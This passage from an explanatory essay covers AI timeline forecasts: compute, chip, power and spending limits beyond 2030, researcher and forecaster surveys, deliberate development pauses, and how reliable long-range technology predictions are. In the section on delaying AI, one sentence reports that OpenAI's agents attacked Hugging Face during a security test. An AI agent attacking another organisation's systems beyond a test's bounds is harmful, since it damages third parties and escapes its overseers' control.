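These figures also assume that survivors keep everything their ancestors learned. If each collapse instead wiped out all progress, neither technology would ever arrive, because both need more than 500 years of uninterrupted work. Survivors would probably keep some of the progress, and how much would differ from one technology to another. Printed books that explain how a neuron works can last for centuries on a dry shelf. But the map of a single human brain would fill an enormous number of disks, and people who could no longer make computers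 couldn't read them.

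## What do limits on chips, power and money mean for AI forecasts beyond 2030?

AI progress could slow sharply even without a coal shortage or industrial collapse. Companies have made AI more capable largely by training it with more compute, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute behind the leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. Compute takes money, chips and electricity, and the world economy grows by only about 3% a year, so this growth has to slow eventually. Several people who study it expect the slowdown to start between 2028 and the early 2030s. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, it could take much longer.

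### How long the inputs can keep growing

Some of the growth in training compute comes from training runs, which have become about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, a run of 100 days, a common guess for OpenAI's GPT-4, would grow to a year in under four years. Epoch thinks companies are unlikely to go much beyond a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the same growth in hardware would raise training compute only 3.4-fold a year.

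According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At the fourfold rate, Anthropic would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, and by late 2032 it would be spending more than the whole world now produces, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

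Investors will stop well before that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will pay for one larger system at a time and see what it earns before committing to the next. Larger systems also take longer to build, so each step will take longer. Spending had not levelled off by 2026, though. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025, much of it in data centres.

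The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' budgets. Epoch finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of it in 2025, so they can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it by 2028 or 2029. Other companies want chips too, so the three companies' growth would probably have to slow sooner.

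Some parts of an AI chip are scarcer than its processor. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and a difficult packaging step that joins the two. In 2024, Epoch found that manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. In October 2025, SK Hynix, the largest supplier, said customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output of memory chips.

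Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly still. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 by 2030, or growth of 15% a year. AI computing can grow faster than that for some time, because AI accounts for only part of data-centre electricity use and chips do more computation per watt every year.

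### Epoch's 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The table gives the largest run that Epoch thought each constraint would allow.

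| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays in passing signals through the system | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

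Epoch estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Llama 3.1. Meta trained that model on 16,000 chips, which needed 1,700 watts each with cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

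Epoch therefore expected power to run short first, then chips. The obstacle to adding power was time more than cost. A developer can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new power lines take about ten, and new plants in the United States were waiting about five years to connect to the grid.

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so the main forecast is hard to check directly, but the supply of hardware has kept up well. Epoch expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30 to 100%, and the computing power of the chips sold has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, partly because each chip is better. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2026 the largest was xAI's Colossus 2, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. The largest site would have to grow only 1.5-fold a year to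 reach 5 gigawatts by 2030.

Other parts of the study look too generous. It assumed that a company might devote 80% of its compute to training, but Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later found a roughly equal split between training, experiments and serving customers. The estimate for data may also be high. Training takes about six FLOP for each parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) and each token (a word or piece of a word). At Epoch's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the web's 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that 240 tokens per parameter might suit one newer design better, which would lower the limit to about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Developers can repeat text about five times without much loss, which would raise either limit 25-fold, and they can use AI systems to generate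 additional text.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still finds that growth will probably continue until 2030, and lists nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons it might not. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects an earlier slowdown, using OpenAI's own spending plans, in which the company's compute growth slows from about 2028. Based on figures for 2026, chips look likely to become the tightest limit first, around 2028, with power and money close behind.

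### Why the wait may be short or very long

On an episode of the podcast *Limitless*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel said that energy, advanced chip production and the share of the economy available for training would run out "by 2028, at most by 2030". For him, the big question was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, would arrive before then. If it doesn't, in his view, the chance of it arriving in any later year is smaller.

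Suppose every tenfold increase in compute has the same chance of being enough. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If growth falls to 40% a year, the same increase takes almost seven years, and the chance of success in any one year drops to about a quarter of what it was. Growth of 40% is roughly what a company would get from a fixed budget if the compute a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, the pace Epoch reported in 2024.

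This illustration assumes that human-level AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has an 8% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032. The chance that it arrives within those six years is then 39% (1 − 0.92<sup>6</sup>). The table shows how the rest of the forecast depends on the yearly chance from 2033 on, and the growth in compute that each chance would correspond to. These figures don't account for wars, bans or other interruptions.

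| Yearly chance from 2033 | Growth in compute from 2033 | Even odds by | Left after 2100 | Left after 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | fourfold a year | 2035 | 0.2% | effectively zero |
| 2% | 40% a year | 2042 | 15% | effectively zero |
| 0.5% | 9% a year | 2071 | 43% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% a year | 2225 | 57% | 23% |

All four rows are the same for the next six years. Someone who accepted the last row could give human-level AI a 39% chance by 2032 and also put almost a quarter of the probability after the year 3000. So someone can forecast "centuries" and still be quite hopeful about the next few years, if they think little will happen once spending stops growing.

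Forecasts also depend on how much compute AI is assumed to need. Xu and Shulman estimated the scale of evolution at about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP, which might serve as a rough upper limit. Getting there from the 2030 run's 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would take about 95 years at 40% growth a year and about 370 at 9%, if physical limits on energy and heat allowed growth to continue that long. If AI needed only a hundred times more compute than the 2030 run, it would take about 14 years at the faster rate and 53 at the slower one.

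### Algorithms, AI researchers and cheaper chips

Progress also comes from better algorithms, which let developers get more from each unit of compute. Suppose they tripled that yield every year, before and after 2032, while the growth of compute fell from fourfold to 40% a year. Together, the two would still give about fourfold growth a year, down from twelvefold. The yearly chance would then fall only from 8% to about 4.7%, and just 2% of the probability would remain after 2100.

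But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. It applies this to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. If the horizon were doubling every four months with fourfold growth in compute, it would double only about every 16 months with growth of 40%. Without this assumption, the slowdown in the table would be less severe. The true effect probably lies between the two, and nobody has yet seen how algorithmic progress changes when compute growth slows.

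AI systems could make up for some of the missing compute by doing the research themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8 to 20% chance that the combined growth of compute and algorithms would triple by 2029. If it did, the yearly chance would rise before any shortage could lower it.

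The table already accounts for cheaper hardware, since the 2% row depends on it. Hardware prices may not keep falling at the same pace, because chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep their progress steady. If the price of compute halved only every eight years, a fixed budget would buy about 9% more compute each year, which matches the 0.5% row. A new kind of chip could also do better than the old trend.

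Recent progress doesn't show which row is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, who did slightly better but not by a meaningful amount. The two groups disagree mostly about what happens after the inputs slow, and the inputs haven't slowed yet.

### What forecasters expect

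AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for the same question was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts instead asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

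An occupation is made of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that some respondents to the earlier survey may not have thought carefully, or may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that machines could do better. Wording also had a large effect in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which asked some researchers for the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of existing, and others for its chance of existing by a given year. The first group gave timelines 57% shorter.

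The survey samples may also be skewed in opposite directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts thinks its own survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel a stricter question. According to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AI system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The panel also included superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

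| Who answered | What has to happen | When asked | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI researchers | Machines could take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Panel of AI experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
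| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | 2032 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. Its date is the earliest in the table, even though its definition requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The people who choose to forecast there are probably unusually interested in AI.

The panel's date of 2050 is easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 applies only if they do. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds around 2057. (This is approximate, because the median person for one question need not be the median person for the other.)

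These figures imply a yearly chance of about 1.7% until 2039, 2.7% between 2050 and 2065, and 2% for the rest of the century. The experts evidently don't expect a few years of fast progress followed by a long slowdown. They may think inputs matter less than Patel thinks they do, or they may have given round dates without considering inputs. Their short-term forecasts look slow, since the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

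Individual forecasters vary as much as the surveys. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who expects slower progress than most in the industry, gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He expects a worldwide compute bottleneck in about 2028, but his dates imply a yearly chance of about 6% both before and after 2034, so he can't expect the bottleneck to matter very much.

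Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, are closer to "soon or much later". According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026*, its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. Although both are well known for expecting superintelligence soon, they give a wait of over a century a higher probability than a steady yearly chance would.

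### What is left after 2100

The 20% probability that the median expert leaves for after 2100 covers several different futures. AGI might be harder to build than people think, or war or a ban might have prevented it. It might exist but cost ten times as much as human labour, or be available only to a government. It might even be on sale while half the panel says it isn't AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this sort of question before. According to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier result after readers pointed out that it had presented forecasts of what panellists would say as forecasts of what would happen.

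AI Impacts' surveys leave out disasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a forecast that assumes "science continues undisrupted". A date from such a survey is therefore researchers' estimate of how long the work will take, and anyone who fears a collapse has to add that risk separately.

The far end of a survey's curve is less reliable than the middle. Zhang and colleagues asked each person for only three points and fitted a smooth curve through them. They chose a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually, although they note that some respondents may think human-level AI will never arrive. The probability for the year 2300 depends mostly on which type of curve is used.

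Hardly anyone now argues openly that AI is centuries away. Erdil writes that the economist William Nordhaus still believed it might be more than 100 years away, and Hanson has talked of waiting out a long innovation pause. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9%, or four people, thought AGI impossible, 22.3% thought it already existed, and just over half thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The possible need for a breakthrough is the best remaining reason to predict a very late date, because companies may not be able to speed one up by buying more chips.

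### Whether people could delay AI on purpose

Some of the slowing in 2026 was deliberate. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little because companies could stop without waiting for their rivals.

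So a company can interrupt its most valuable work if it is frightened enough. But Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing through the same summer. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), the US government relies on a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release. Researchers also disagree about whether development should slow. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34% preferred a slower pace over the next five years and 34% preferred a faster one.

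A short pause delays AI by less than its own length if factories keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to hold back AI while the world's compute doubles every six months. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the pace doubles every year. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at today's pace. With this acceleration, it would take three. If everyone stopped research for two years but kept building data centres, research would restart at four times today's pace and finish about three and a half years after the pause began. The two-year pause would therefore delay AI by less than six months.

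A delay of centuries would therefore require limits on chips as well as on research, and those limits would have to cover smaller and smaller projects. If the price of compute kept halving every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1 million in twenty years, and many more organisations could carry one out in secret. Governments would have to stop chips from improving, or inspect almost everyone who owned them, and keep doing so for hundreds of years through every change of government and rivalry between states.

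## Are predictions about the distant future less reliable than predictions about the near future?

Almost everything that would determine when a technology arrives centuries from now is unknown, including whether governments could enforce a ban on AI for hundreds of years. Many people conclude that predictions of distant dates are worthless, and they often cite forecasts that were badly wrong. The most famous of these was that a technology would take at least a million years to arrive.

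### Long dates that failed

On 7 October 1903, Charles Manly tried to fly a machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, but it dropped into the Potomac River. Two days later the *New York Times* mocked Langley in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve into a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. He argued that a machine, unlike a bird that keeps trying to fly, is passive matter that can't help to improve itself, so mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to make one fly. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial was published.

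The writer gave no reason for making the two figures for machines a thousand times the two for birds. The figures for birds were guesses too. Flight in birds took millions of years to evolve, so a correct figure with the same multiplier would have pushed the forecast into the billions. The main mistake was to assume that engineers must work more slowly than evolution. Xu and Shulman assumed the opposite when they argued that engineers would need no more computation than evolution used, and engineers did achieve flight faster than evolution had.

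The writer also argued, more sensibly, that workshops never build a machine exactly as the designer calculated it, and that flight might require more precision than the mechanics of the day could achieve. That was a reason to doubt Langley's machine, but it didn't justify predicting a wait of a million years.

Experts did little better. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article against human flight on 22 October 1903, and *They Wouldn't Believe* suggests that such arguments are one reason so many Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' success. Purdue University's *The Future of Information Technology* lists a prediction by Wilbur Wright, who by his own later account told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. Wright knew the problem as well as anyone alive, but he was flying two years later.

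The same list includes the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later. Rutherford named no date, so his mistake was about whether atomic power was possible at all.

Alan Turing's long-range prediction is still unsettled. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a machine that could pass for a person with no questions barred. Turing thought it would take "at least 100 years". He gave only a lower limit, so a success before 2052 would prove him wrong. Some people may count a 2025 result as a success. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the judges had only five minutes of typed conversation, which may be an easier test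 than the one Newman described.

### Short dates that failed

Optimists have been just as obviously wrong. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* repeats an energy-business joke that fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill thought a space colony for 10,000 people might be ready as early as 1988.

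A reader of Freethought Blogs, replying to Marcus's remark about flying machines, recalled that people in the 1950s and 1960s expected personal aircraft, supersonic airliners on every international route and hotels on the Moon. Engineers built a supersonic airliner, but it lost money, and airlines stopped flying it in 2003. The reader thought passenger planes had become slightly slower since the 1960s because airlines cared more about fuel than speed. The forecasters had extrapolated what engineers could do and overlooked what people would pay for. This is one form of the disinclination that Chalmers counts among his defeaters.

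### Why famous errors prove little

Fifty bad forecasts could come from sixty predictions or six thousand, so measuring the forecasters' reliability requires counting their successes too, but unremarkable predictions that came true are rarely listed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people on both sides of the debate over whether long-range forecasting works argue from anecdotes, citing either a few impressive successes or a few disasters.

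Past cases are also a poor guide to the reliability of very long forecasts, because these can be proved wrong long before they can be proved right. The *Times* editorial could fail within weeks, but nobody could have confirmed it before the year 1,001,903. Anyone who said in 1903 that teleportation was a million years away has not been proved wrong, and doesn't appear on the lists. So every million-year forecast settled so far must have failed by giving too late a date, however good such forecasts are in general. Short forecasts can fail by giving too early a date, as Bhabha's did when the time passed and nothing happened.

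The lists are also careless. Purdue's attributes the remark "Everything that can be invented has been invented" to a commissioner of the US Patent Office in 1989, but the commissioner held office around 1900 and almost certainly never said it. Marcus's example is imprecise too. Another reader pointed out that people were already flying in balloons two hundred years before he wrote.

Grading all of a forecaster's predictions is better, but the result depends on who grades them. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%. Kurzweil had put the accuracy of his own forecasts for 2009 at 86%. Luu found that most predictions by another futurist, Jacque Fresco, were too far in the future to grade.

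### What scored forecasts show

Open Philanthropy, a funder that makes long-term bets, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser, who was working there, looked for studies that had scored large collections of such forecasts and found only a few, all with serious flaws. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Something like the internet would meet that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and few studies compared the forecasts with a simple method such as extending the existing trend.

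Some of the precise forecasts in his collection were close. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was a little over 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, when it was about 370. Both concern large totals that change slowly, and both forecasters could start from decades of measurements.

New inventions are harder to predict. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experienced technologists rate each one, and they judged that about 45% had come true on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications succeeded, but in each of the other fields fewer than half did. The best forecasts included cheap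 worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included the use of nuclear explosives for mining and two forecasts of human hibernation, the closest thing on the list to brain preservation.

Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they could have meant this. They had also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between one to five and five to one, or a chance of 17 to 83%. Their "very likely" innovations must therefore have had a chance above 83%, so they were much too confident. The "very likely" list shows that these two forecasters were too optimistic about new inventions. But it contains only things they expected to happen, so it could hardly reveal an error like that of the *Times*, and it can't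 show which inventions they failed to imagine.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has kept the most careful records of forecasting accuracy, though more for politics than for technology. He concluded from his early studies that experts' accuracy declined toward chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. In Tetlock's later tournaments, according to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a little over a year before a question closed. The best forecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead.

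Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose events that are rare in any one year, such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or a border moving. If a border has a 1 in 200 chance of moving each year, someone who always predicts no change will be right 88% of the time over 25 years. Because high scores are this easy to get, comparing specialists with generalists is more useful than looking at scores alone. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster for longer-range forecasts on the topics where specialists had no advantage.

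This suggests a rough test for longer forecasts. If experts can't predict next year's developments in their field better than outsiders can, there is little reason to trust the dates they predict for developments over the next century.

### How AI researchers' dates have moved

In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Their predictions looked very accurate when Alexander checked them in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

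AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the predictions were very inaccurate. All nine milestones that Alexander could then score had come earlier than predicted. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey, met five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones had almost no relation to the actual order.

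Alexander suspects that the success in 2016 was partly luck. People may give about the same number of years for a hard-sounding task whenever they are asked, and in 2016 that number happened to be right. In the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years.

The most distant dates behaved differently, as his figures show:

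| Milestone | Even odds by, in 2016 survey | Even odds by, in 2022 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 29 years earlier |
| Match the best in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2051 | 2027 | 24 years earlier |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | 14 years earlier |
| Decode an unknown language from a parallel text | 2036 | 2032 | 4 years earlier |
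| The other 28 milestones | 2026 or sooner | 2024 to 2032 | from 1 year earlier to 8 years later |

For the four most distant milestones, researchers in 2022 predicted earlier dates than those predicted in 2016, and the later the 2016 date, the larger the change. They predicted later dates for all but one of the nearer milestones.

Distant dates also depend more on wording. In a 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that AI would classify unfamiliar images by 2020 when asked for a year, and by 2026 when asked for a probability, a gap of six years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date for machines that could do all human work from 2061 to 2138, a gap of 77 years. The same change in wording also gave a much later date in AI Impacts' latest survey.

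An older survey shows disagreement growing in the same way. Muehlhauser reports that some of the 100 most cited AI scientists gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 33 years for the 10% date, 110 for the 50% date and 342 for the 90% date.

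None of this evidence covers forecasts made centuries ahead. Tetlock's oldest forecasts date from 1988, and scoring 300-year forecasts the same way would require a collection from the 1720s with dates and probabilities. Astronomers come closest to having one. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in 1758, and it did. No comparable record exists for technology, so anyone estimating the accuracy of forecasts about AI or uploading centuries ahead has to reason about how errors grow.

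### How errors grow with distance

A small error in a growth rate compounds. Suppose a forecaster expects something to grow by 2% a year, and it grows by 1%:

| Years | Growth at 1% a year | Growth at 2% a year | Forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 times | 1.22 times | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 2.7 |
| 300 | 20 times | 380 times | 19 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 times | 400 million times | 19,000 |

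An error in the assumed growth rate that hardly matters after ten years makes a forecast useless after a thousand, or much sooner if growth is faster. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 the country already had about 45 million, 200 times as many, although most of them were small machines that nobody in 1968 would have thought to count.

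An error in the assumed growth rate affects predicted dates less than predicted amounts. If a technology becomes possible once the economy is 380 times larger, it will arrive in 300 years at 2% annual growth and in about 600 at 1%. When growth is 1% instead of the predicted 2%, the forecast of the economy's size in 300 years is wrong by a factor of 19, but the date is wrong only by a factor of two. A technology that needs an economy 22% larger would likewise take about 20 years instead of 10. The error in years is thirty times larger for the distant date, but it is the same as a proportion, so a range of "300 to 600 years" is no vaguer in that sense than "10 to 20".

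This holds only while growth continues, and unforeseen events can end it or change its direction. Muehlhauser quotes Kahn and Wiener's warning that almost any day might bring a turning point, and that at least one was likely over several decades. They wrote that a "surprise-free" projection, which leaves such events out, might be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have much less than a 1% chance of happening. If each decade has a 10% chance of an event that invalidates a forecast, the forecast has a 73% chance of lasting 30 years, a 4% chance of lasting 300 and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand.

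*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a post about a forecasting tournament, similarly complains that a long forecast depends on so many other outcomes that the answers "read more like opinion polls". That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because surprises can make a predicted outcome more likely as well as less likely, and many make no difference. For example, the First World War didn't invalidate a forecast that people would one day cross the Atlantic by air. It sped up aircraft development, and two British airmen made the first non-stop crossing in 1919.

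### Bostrom's traveller

Bostrom denies that predictions must become less reliable the further into the future they reach. He writes that it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours. He adds that scientists might find the very distant future of humanity relatively easy to predict, since it depends largely on cosmology.

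He is right that uncertainty about the near future doesn't automatically carry over to the distant future. Suppose economic growth averages 2% a year but varies randomly by about 3 percentage points from one year to the next. Nobody could forecast next year's growth with much confidence. Over 300 years, the good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and about two times in three the economy's final size would be within a factor of 1.7 of what the average implies. Misjudging the average by a single percentage point would cause a much larger error. Economists' inability to predict next year's growth is therefore a bad reason to doubt forecasts for the next three centuries. A better reason is that they don't know what the average rate will be over that period.

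Some distant predictions are more reliable than near ones. Energy use on Earth will not keep growing by 2.3% a year for another thousand years, because the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable first. Nobody can be nearly as confident about whether it will grow by 2.3% next year. Bostrom points out that if we can rule out even one scenario, the future is predictable to some degree.

However, the prediction that the traveller will arrive within five hours depends on people having driven that road before and knowing that even the slow routes take less time than that. If nobody knew how long the road was, the most anyone could say is that she would arrive eventually. The same is true of uploading, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a copy needs. Bostrom's completion conjecture therefore has no date.

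She also has to keep going. If she has a 5% chance of abandoning the trip in any hour, she has a 77% chance of completing a five-hour journey but only a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-hour one. Research also has to continue, so Bostrom's example supports the claim that uploading will probably exist in the long run if research goes on, but not a prediction that it will arrive in a particular century.

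A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's review, was puzzled that people keep asking the question in such general terms, since the answer is trivially yes for some predictions and trivially no for others. Physics and neuroscience can help determine whether AI and uploading are possible, however far off they may be. But when they arrive also depends on growth, money and politics, where forecasting errors accumulate.

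### What "a million years" can mean

Few people who give very long dates have worked them out. Alexander describes Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI tend to fall about 30 years after they are made. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience, and late enough that nobody will ask which current research will produce the AI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with no idea when it will arrive tend to guess 10 to 50 years, because anything longer feels overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle.

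A prediction of a million years may express an attitude in the same way. The *Times* writer was making fun of Langley, and ended by suggesting that people might use their efforts "more profitably". Tetlock gave a similar kind of answer when someone asked him for a long-term prediction at a Long Now Foundation event (2015). He said that an audience in 2515 would regard the way people judged political debate in 2015 with about as much contempt as we have for the Salem witch trials. He was criticising the present, and could have made the same point with the year 2415. In the same session he gave a proper forecast, with a ten-year deadline, a quantity to measure and a probability of 0.7.

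One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the speaker would object to a different number. Miller's "thousands or even millions" covers a factor of a thousand, compared with a factor of ten for the editorial's range, so he was evidently not trying to distinguish one distant century from another. Someone who speaks this way may mean that the technology is possible in principle, that no current research leads to it, and that listeners shouldn't plan around it.

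Taken literally, a prediction of a million years implies great confidence about the near future. If the chance of success is the same every year and the average wait is a million years, the chance of success within a century is 1 in 10,000. On this reading, the *Times* gave odds of about five million to one against a flight in the next 69 days. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave a human brain emulation a 50% chance by 2125, which is about 5,000 times the chance implied by a literal million years. If Miller meant only that people now alive shouldn't expect to be uploaded, he and the neuroscientists hardly disagree.
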